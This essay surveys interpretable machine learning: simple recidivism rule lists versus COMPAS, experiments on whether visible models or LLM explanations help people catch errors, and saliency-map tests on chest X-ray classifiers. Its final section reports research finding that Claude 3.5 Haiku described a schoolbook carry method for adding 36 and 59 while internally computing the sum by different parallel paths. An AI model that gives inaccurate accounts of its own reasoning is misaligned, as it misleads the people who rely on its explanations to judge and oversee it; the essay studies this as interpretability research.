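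Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a weighted sum of two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, predicted recidivism nearly as accurately as COMPAS. The company behind COMPAS objected that they had probably developed and tested their formula on the same sample, which would exaggerate its accuracy. It also took the result as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well.

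Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) give some support to both sides in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. On the Florida data, their logistic regression with five basic facts was right 68 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS. They then used records from two other states with ten more facts about each person, including employment and drug use. The extra facts hardly changed the share of correct yes-or-no predictions but improved the ranking of people by risk. An official who can place only some people in a supervision programme needs such a ranking, and predictions of only "arrest" or "no arrest" cannot provide a detailed one.

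The rule list also reproduces the racial gap that ProPublica found in COMPAS, wrongly predicting arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because black defendants in the data were younger and had more recorded crimes, an average of 4.4 against 2.6 for white defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that even the single rule "predict arrest if the person is 24 or younger" wrongly flags black defendants more often, by about 10 percentage points.

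A readable rule can still be unjust. The rule list's first line predicts that every man of 18 to 20 will be arrested, even if he has no record, while a woman of the same age and history gets a different prediction. A defendant's lawyer can at least see this and object. Rudin, Wang and Coker do not recommend using the list in court. Researchers can also build fairness into the search for rules, as *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) does by adapting CORELS.

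### The case against black boxes in court

Rudin argues that if a readable model predicts as well as a secret one, a court that keeps the secret one accepts several disadvantages for no benefit.

A judge cannot combine a secret score with other information. COMPAS ignores the current charge, so a person accused of kidnapping who has no earlier record can receive the lowest score, 1. The judge is supposed to allow for the charge, but doesn't know how many points age or past arrests contributed, and so can't tell how much the charge should add. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS by a defendant, Loomis, partly because the score was only advisory. The law professor Brandon Garrett observed that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

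Another problem is undetected error. Rudin calculates that if clerks make mistakes in 1 percent of entries, more than half of all questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (the exact figure is 73 percent). The risk to the score itself is lower. The violence score uses only 26 items, and at the same error rate 23 percent of people would have a mistake in at least one of them, which is still a lot of people. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole, found a mistake on his COMPAS form but could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected his score.

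Readable models also help teams find errors in their data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team correct the data and its own assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm would have.

Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require vendors to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital or court could then see how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

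Vendors would lose their trade secrets, and few customers would pay for a four-line model that anyone can copy. Rudin regards this as a major obstacle that only policy can remove. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public, but accepts that too broad a policy rule could drive companies away from useful work. The company behind COMPAS replied that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables and the scoring, though this access does not extend to the person being scored. By 2020 the company was trying to patent the model, which would let it publish the formula and keep control of its use.

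### Why an accurate simple model may exist

The three rules might have been a lucky find. Rudin argues that they were not, using an idea that the statistician Leo Breiman named after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

{ f : error(f) ≤ error of the best model + ε }

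If the best model is wrong about 33 percent of defendants and ε is 1 percentage point, every model that is wrong about at most 34 percent belongs to the set.

A model with one rule shows why the size of the set of well-performing models matters. Suppose the rule predicts arrest for anyone younger than a cutoff age, which can be set to the day, and a cutoff counts as simple if it is a multiple of five years. If every cutoff between 22 and 28 does almost equally well, the set spans six years, and any span that long must include a simple cutoff, in this case 25. If only cutoffs between 23.1 and 23.4 do well, the set includes no simple cutoff.

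*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) sets out the general argument, which treats models as points, with similar models close together. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within distance δ. If the Rashomon set (the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, it also contains the simple model nearest to the ball's centre. If it contains several such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least that many simple models.

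Noise tends to make the set large. If two 22-year-olds with the same record behave differently after release, no model can predict both correctly from age and record alone. Many models therefore end up with similar errors. This fits the Florida results, where very different algorithms performed about equally well. Problems with little noise may not have such large sets, according to the 2025 paper.

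That matters because Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables, not from images or text. A photograph of a cat leaves little doubt about the right label. Yet in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), networks trained on images with different random settings often ended up almost equally accurate. On simple datasets such as handwritten digits, every trained network fell within a small margin of the best. On harder ones, the group of networks within the margin grew more slowly as the margin widened. But a large group of accurate neural networks may not include one that people can read. The argument also needs simple models that are nearly as accurate as the complex ones, and nobody has a short rule list that accurate for pixels.

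Until recently, researchers could argue that the Rashomon set was large but could rarely list the models in it. *VAR* (2025) reports that complete lists are now possible for decision trees and additive models, while rule lists and neural networks still require sampling. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a more efficient way to compute the set for decision trees and tests it on data that include the COMPAS records. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) samples from several families of models at once, so a team can compare a readable model with the black boxes that match it.

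*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that when a few records change, widening the margin slightly keeps every model from the old set in the new one. Correcting 1 percent of the records can change any model's error rate by at most 1 percentage point, so widening the margin by 2 points is always enough. This guarantee is fairly weak for the Florida data, because ProPublica estimated that it had matched 3.75 percent of records to the wrong person. Correcting those records would require widening the margin by up to 7.5 points, which is more than the differences between the models in question.

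The same idea helps explain the dispute over race. Many surrogates imitate COMPAS about equally well, some using race and some not, so a good fit cannot show which inputs COMPAS uses. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage for a team choosing a new model, because experts can pick the version they find most sensible. The choice can still change the prediction for a particular person. The printed rule list predicts that a 23-year-old with two prior offences will be arrested, while another list from the same study, whose second rule stops at age 22, predicts no arrest.

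## Apartment prices: whether a readable model helps people catch its errors

Rudin's argument for readable models assumes that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong, as doctors did with the asthma term. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data so that they could not change the hypotheses to fit the results.

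Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment and a model's prediction of its price. The simpler of two models used only two of the facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

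The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups had a model's help, and a fifth had none. The model used either two inputs or all eight, and its working was either visible or hidden. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers chose cases where the two-input and eight-input models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so all four groups saw identical predictions and only the presentation differed.

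After ten practice apartments, each participant judged twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured three things:

- *Simulation*: how far the guess was from the model's actual prediction.
- *Following*: how far the person's own estimate was from the model's prediction on ten ordinary apartments. A smaller distance means that the person followed the model more closely.
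- *Catching errors*: the same distance on two odd apartments that the model priced far too high. Here a larger distance is better.

The two odd apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The same model priced it at about $1.5 million.

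### What people did with the visible model

People who were shown how the two-input model worked predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight inputs and their weights did worst, even worse than the groups who weren't shown how their model worked.

Seeing the simple model did not make people follow it more. On ordinary apartments, people who saw it made estimates about as far from the model's predictions as people with the hidden eight-input model did, although they reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. All four groups with a model made smaller errors than the group without one but larger errors than the model alone, so following it more closely would have helped.

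People who could see how the model calculated its prices stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, the four groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's. Their estimates for that apartment were more accurate than the model's but less accurate than those of people who had no model.

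New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so a second experiment with 750 new participants divided the prices by ten. The results were much the same.

### Too many numbers on the screen

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and then revised their estimates with a model's help. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved half the distance. People who could see how the simple model worked moved no further than people who used the eight-input model with its workings hidden. But this time, people who could see a model's workings were no worse at correcting its errors.

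Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. First, weights and sums on the screen may distract people from the apartment, while people who first price it on their own have already looked at it. Second, people tend to stay near a number they have just given. In the first two experiments, that number was their guess at the model's output. People who could see the formula guessed, correctly, that the output would be high, but those who couldn't tended to assume that the model would allow for the strange layout, and guessed lower.

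The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the distraction explanation by removing the guessing step. It used only the two-input model and two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half the participants saw a red message saying that this combination was unusual. Among those who didn't see the message, people shown the model's working again stayed closer to its inflated prices. People who saw the message departed further from the model's prices, and the difference between visible and hidden working was no longer significant.

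This supports the distraction explanation, though the message also identified exactly what to look at. For the smaller, 350-square-foot apartment, the results were still in the same direction, but too weak to rule out chance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers could train a second model to flag unusual cases, and could hide a model's workings until the user asks for them. Such flags would not have caught the asthma error, however, because pneumonia patients with asthma are not rare.

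### Better decisions or only more agreement

The apartment experiments showed people a whole model. Many earlier studies had tested local explanations, which explain a single prediction, and found that they made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent and people with the AI's help 75 percent. When the AI is much better than the people, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their score, even if they are no better at judging its advice.

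Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their studies had 1,626 participants and three tasks: deciding whether a beer review was positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an answer to the logic question.

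People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, 89 percent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw highlights of the words behind the answer. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

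An exception was book reviews, where the explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of its mistakes on these reviews, and Bansal and colleagues think participants learned to distrust the AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. They did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. The apartment results fit this pattern.

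Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The experiments varied widely, so explanations could have helped in some and harmed in others even though their average effect was near zero.

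### Advice from language models

Language models write fluent explanations of almost any answer, and that fluency could make the explanations more informative or merely more persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied predictions, with or without a written explanation. Neither neutral nor persuasive explanations changed people's accuracy. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. A later analysis of the data suggested that much of the increase with explanations came from cases where the model was wrong.

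In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right in 75 percent of cases. Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used science and mathematics problems that the participants probably could not solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some participants saw the model's chain of thought or a summary of it, while others saw an argument for its answer or arguments for and against it.

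The table separates good advice from bad. For the science problems, the last column follows from the published accuracy figures.

| Task | What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars | No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Used cars | Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Science problems | Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% |
| Science problems | Chain of thought | 76.0% | 55.2% |
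| Science problems | Summary of the chain of thought | 64.6% | 52.2% |
| Science problems | Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Science problems | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The gain in accuracy on used cars depends on how often the advice was right. Accepting 4.7 percentage points more of the right advice, which made up three quarters of the total, raises accuracy by 3.5 points, while accepting 2.3 points more of the wrong advice lowers it by 0.6. Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. People who accepted all the advice would have scored 75 percent, while the four groups in the study averaged between 62 and 67 percent.

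Some groups also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its technical details. Seeing these verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. People took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate this. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same shifts in behaviour would have lowered accuracy slightly.

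Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that chains of thought persuade people without informing them. People who saw the chain of thought accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and they were as accurate as those who saw both sides, at 60.4 percent. The group with no explanation had the highest false trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

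Compared with no explanation, arguments on both sides did the most to reduce how often people accepted wrong answers. That would matter most where a wrong answer could do serious harm. But each group had only 25 people, and the difference was about six wrong answers in a hundred.

### Experts under the influence of wrong advice

Most of these participants were lay people, but specialists also only partly resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged trust.

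Other studies found smaller effects. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists' accuracy in classifying cases rose by 3 percentage points after they saw correct AI advice and fell by 7 after they saw incorrect advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see it and in 19 of 47 when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and many of the errors made with the AI would have happened without it.

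### Testing the people who will use the system

These experiments work well for isolating how a display affects a quick decision. The used-car participants judged 16 cars in about 17 minutes, and Bansal and colleagues' participants typically spent 17 seconds on a review. But a development team may study one model for months, looking for faults in the model rather than estimating the price of one apartment.

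Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this themselves when they designed the odd apartments. They read the formula, which plainly overvalued extra bathrooms, and they note that a hidden model would have made the apartments harder to design. The researchers could see where the model would fail from the same weights that seem to have distracted participants. No controlled experiment described here tests that kind of long inspection, and the evidence that it works comes from individual cases such as the pneumonia model.

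A team therefore cannot infer from a model's form that its users will understand it well enough to catch mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates an explanation's utility, meaning whether it helps people reach their goal, from its faithfulness and plausibility. Asking people whether an explanation was useful is a poor substitute for measuring its utility. In the beer task, 70 percent of people who saw highlighted words chosen by an expert rated the AI's help as useful, against 57 percent of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the group who saw the highlights was not significantly more accurate.

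A hospital could test a risk model by giving its own doctors realistic cases, including some where the model is known to be wrong. One group would see only the prediction, and another would also see the graphs or explanation. The hospital would then count how often each group accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, and could use these counts as criteria for adopting the model. Finding small effects would take a fairly large test. Even with 240 people judging 16 cars each, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least 3.7 percentage points.

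## Chest X-rays: testing whether heat maps show what the model uses

When patient records are stored in tables, a hospital can choose a model its doctors can read, because entries such as age or asthma have a meaning of their own. A single pixel in an X-ray does not, so developers mostly use neural networks for medical images and often add a saliency map, a heat map meant to show which parts of the image influenced the network's output. Clinical practices that use AI on chest X-rays already rely on these maps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. A radiologist who sees a red patch over a shadow in the lung will probably believe that the network found the shadow.

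### From two pixels to a heat map

The simplest method comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It asks how fast the network's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Take an invented network that sees two pixels, a in the lung and b in the corner of the image, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Its score for disease is

S = max(0, a + 3b − 1)

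With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.5. Brightening a by 0.1 raises the score to 0.6, while brightening b by 0.1 raises it to 0.8. The score's rate of change is 1 for a and 3 for b. These two rates form the gradient, so the map colours the corner three times as strongly as the lung.

In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every image. In a network, it holds only near the image for which it was computed. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the sum is −0.2 and the score is 0. Small changes to a or b leave the score at 0, so the map is blank. For a real network, one backward pass through the layers gives the gradient for every pixel. Nobody has to outline diseased areas by hand, which makes the method attractive in medicine, where radiologists' time is expensive.

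The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. Some methods therefore multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness. In the first image, this gives the amounts the pixels added to the sum, 0.9 for the lung pixel and 0.6 for the corner, whereas the gradient alone ranks the corner higher. Integrated gradients refines this method by averaging the gradient over a series of images, from a blank one to the real one, before multiplying. Maps of sensitivity and maps of contribution can disagree about the same network even when both are calculated correctly.

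Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on a late layer of the network instead of on pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of one class's score with respect to every value in a feature map and averages these gradients into a single weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and drops negative results:

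heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ)

Here Aₖ is a feature map and αₖ is its weight. Suppose there are two positions and two feature maps. The first map has values 2 and 0 and a weight of 0.5, and the second has values 1 and 3 and a weight of −0.4. The first position gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The second gets −1.2, which is set to 0 because it is negative, so the heat map highlights only the first position.

The resulting grid is coarse (14 by 14 cells in two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss), and software stretches it over the image. But the map is specific to one class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" marks only the cat. Guided Backprop, an older method that works on pixels, produces nearly the same sharp picture for "cat" and for "dog".

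### Networks that recognised the source of the image

In 2020, several research groups reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such models learn. Their first dataset was built in the usual way, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. A network could label every image correctly by telling the two sources apart, without detecting any disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that predicts the label in its training data but is unrelated to what it is supposed to detect.

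The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, from hospitals in one region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset, although the Spanish positive and negative images came from more similar places. Simpler networks had the same problem, and it remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted as positive only those Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

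They then made heat maps with a variant of integrated gradients. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letter that labels the patient's left or right side, and others highlighted arrows added for publication, the diaphragm or the edges of the image. In one positive image, the strongest colours were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

To check whether the side markers affected the model's predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, a rise that multiplies the odds by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the published p-values, none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. In another negative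 image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

### Whether a heat map would have given the shortcut away

The drop in accuracy at other hospitals revealed a problem, the heat maps suggested its cause, and the swaps confirmed it. A doctor looking at one patient's map would probably have learned less, and would have seen nothing suspicious if it happened to mark the lungs. The side markers stood out as a problem only because they appeared in many maps and someone knew that their style differed between the two sources.

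Some shortcuts have no location for a heat map to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast alone help separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had no such shortcut. A network that relied on sharpness might produce a map that marks the ribs or lungs because fine detail is visible there, and a radiologist could wrongly conclude that the classification had a medical basis.

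Testing at a new hospital can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and whether the beam entered from the front or the back, even in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a network that relies partly on sex will look accurate at both.

### Randomising the network

DeGrave and colleagues tested their maps by changing the images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed changing the network instead.

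Their first test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. For one large image classifier they did this in 17 steps, making a new map after each. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that depends on what the trained network learned has to change. In the two-pixel example, replacing the weights 1 and 3 with 2 and 0.5 would make the lung the stronger colour. An edge detector's picture would stay the same, because it marks sharp changes in brightness without using any network.

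The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The network can only memorise which image has which label. Adebayo and colleagues trained it until it got more than 95 percent of the training labels right, but it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

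The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop failed. It computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in many layers had been randomized, although the map no longer agreed with the original about which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it. Because the method multiplies by the input, the bird's shape appears in the map whatever the network computes.

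Selvaraju and colleagues had recommended Guided Grad-CAM because it shows fine detail, such as the stripes on a tiger cat, and in their experiments it helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. But the fine detail comes from Guided Backprop, which would draw much the same stripes for a network that had never been able to recognise a cat. In the terms used earlier, the stripes are plausible, because they look like a good reason for the answer "tiger cat", but they are not faithful.

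A method's result on the random-weights test depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images Guided Backprop passed too, since it marked the object that each network used. Passing shows only that a map responds to the weights, and for real images nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

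The method behind the COVID-19 maps also multiplies by the input, or more exactly by the difference between the image and a set of comparison images, so a white letter on a dark background could stand out partly because it is bright. The swaps are much stronger evidence that the networks used the letter.

### Comparing the maps with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) instead asked whether heat maps mark the place where a radiologist sees the problem. They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and implanted devices.

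Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. A separate group of three did the same task as a human benchmark, because experts also disagree about where a finding begins and ends. Saporta and colleagues then scored both the maps and the benchmark group against the reference in two ways:

- *Overlap* is the area that both outlines cover, divided by the area that at least one covers. If a map marks 100 pixels, the reference marks 50 and they share 30, the overlap is 30 / 120 = 0.25.
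- *Hit rate* is the share of cases in which the single strongest point lies inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average overlap was about a quarter lower than the benchmark group's, and its hit rate was 29 percent lower. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. But its overlap was higher than the benchmark group's on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and fluid-filled lung tissue.

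The results for implanted devices are harder to interpret. The network detected devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the strongest point of the map fell on the device in only 36 percent of cases. The map may not have shown what the network used, or the network may have recognised a pacemaker from a short piece of wire or from something else that patients with pacemakers have in common. Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the network or the saliency method is responsible for a poor match.

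Agreement with experts measures a heat map's plausibility. If a network relies on the side marker, a faithful map must highlight the marker and will score badly against any radiologist's outline. A map that always coloured the lungs would score better but hide the network's reliance on the marker.

### Tests on vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about an image, and developers often illustrate the answers with attention maps, which show how much weight the model gave each part of the image. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested these maps on chest X-rays by covering parts of the image. For most models, they divided each X-ray into 256 squares, covered one square at a time with grey and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. This produced a second map, showing which squares affect the answer.

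The table compares the two maps for four models. A correlation of 1 means the maps rank the squares in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The last two columns give the share of each map that lies inside the box a radiologist drew around the finding.

| Model | Correlation of the two maps | Attention inside the box | Covering effect inside the box |
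|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | −0.10 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.17 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.12 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.14 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it hardly uses the image. It gave the same answer from the question alone in 99.1 percent of cases. Qwen3-VL's attention map looks best to a radiologist because it has the largest share of attention inside the box, but covering that area had little effect on the answer. On a second dataset, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, at about 0.06. The safer conclusion is therefore that attention is almost unrelated to which squares matter, rather than that it points to the wrong ones.

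Sadanandan and Behzadan ran part of the same protocol on two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps. The maps passed, so the tests can detect a map that works. But the difference from MedGemma is smaller than a pass suggests. For one classifier, 21 percent of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outlines, about the same as the best MedGemma result. When the researchers revealed the image piece by piece in the order suggested by the map, that classifier scored 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order.

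Covering squares can also mislead. A finding that extends over several squares raises the redundancy problem described earlier for erasure tests. A grey square is unlike anything in a normal X-ray, so the model may react to the square itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, recommends making certain networks ignore the hidden area instead of painting over it, and notes that this is not yet common in medical imaging. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills but never got a positive correlation for the models in question.

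One alternative is to build the map into the model. *MedicalPatchNet* scores separate patches of the X-ray and makes its prediction from those scores, so it needs no second method to produce the map. Its AUC was 0.907 on ten findings, against 0.908 for an ordinary network, and 0.902 against 0.911 on a longer list of 14. The map accurately shows where the evidence came from, but a doctor still has to guess what the model detected there.

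### Explanation or validation

Ghassemi and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind offer false hope to doctors and patients, and that careful validation matters more. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument this way: explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not decide about one patient. Users often cannot tell whether a single explanation makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that health professionals care more about reliable information than about how it was produced, and that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise, as some of the user experiments also found. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar objection from Babic and colleagues, who use the term "ersatz understanding" for people's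 feeling that they understand the black box better when they don't.

Cinà and colleagues reply that a hospital can demand both thorough validation and an explanation. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary practice, and quickly become outdated. If an explanation shows that a model is medically implausible, developers can drop it before anyone pays for a trial. But they concede much of the point about images. When a map marks a kidney, nobody can tell whether the model recognised a kidney. By contrast, a marked glucose value in a patient's record has a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether it makes sense.

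DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals, because a model that relies on a shortcut can still perform well when tested at a new hospital. Their study is good evidence that heat maps help researchers audit a model by looking at many maps and following up with experiments, but it isn't evidence that a single map helps a doctor. The 2026 results make that benefit to doctors seem less likely for vision-language models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, describes current explanations as unstable, only partly faithful and too little tested in clinics.

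Validation also has to account for shortcuts. A hospital could test a COVID-19 model on positive and negative patients X-rayed by the same staff on the same machines, with similar numbers of men and women in each group. A model that relied on markers, sharpness or sex would then do badly, even if the hospital didn't know in advance which of these it used.

### What a requirement for heat maps secures

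Suppose a hospital specifies only that "the system shall display a heat map for each finding". Radiologists would have something to look at, and auditors could search the maps for odd patterns. But the requirement doesn't make the map depend on the trained network, or the marked area affect the output, so a supplier could meet it with Guided Backprop, or even an edge detector, and the maps would look convincing. The same question arises outside medicine, since European aviation guidance also lists saliency methods.

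A more useful requirement would name the method and the purpose of the map, and set tests for both map and model. It could require, for example, that the maps change when the supplier randomises the model's weights. It could also require that, in a stated share of test images, hiding the most strongly marked tenth of the image lowers the score more than hiding random areas of the same size. If doctors are to use the maps, the hospital must also test the maps with them, as described earlier for risk models.

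The supplier should also have to show that swapping side markers between images changes the score no more than swapping random patches does. This test requires no heat maps, and DeGrave and colleagues' networks would have failed it.

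## How Claude adds two numbers and how it says it does

A language model can give reasons for its answers when asked, unlike an X-ray classifier, which developers explain with heat maps. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. This method is correct, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the computation behind the answer and found that the model had used a different method.

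### Two paths to 95

Claude had to answer in one word, so it produced the sum in a single forward pass, which is one run of the text through the network's layers. Different internal parts, which the researchers call features, handled the size of the sum and its last digit. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a final 6 and a final 9 led to a feature for that pair, and then to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

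Pupils add the ones column first because they need the carried 1 for the tens, whereas Claude's two paths run in parallel and join only near the end. The feature for "a final 6 plus a final 9" works like an entry in an addition table that the network has memorised. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, shows why the network needs such a table.

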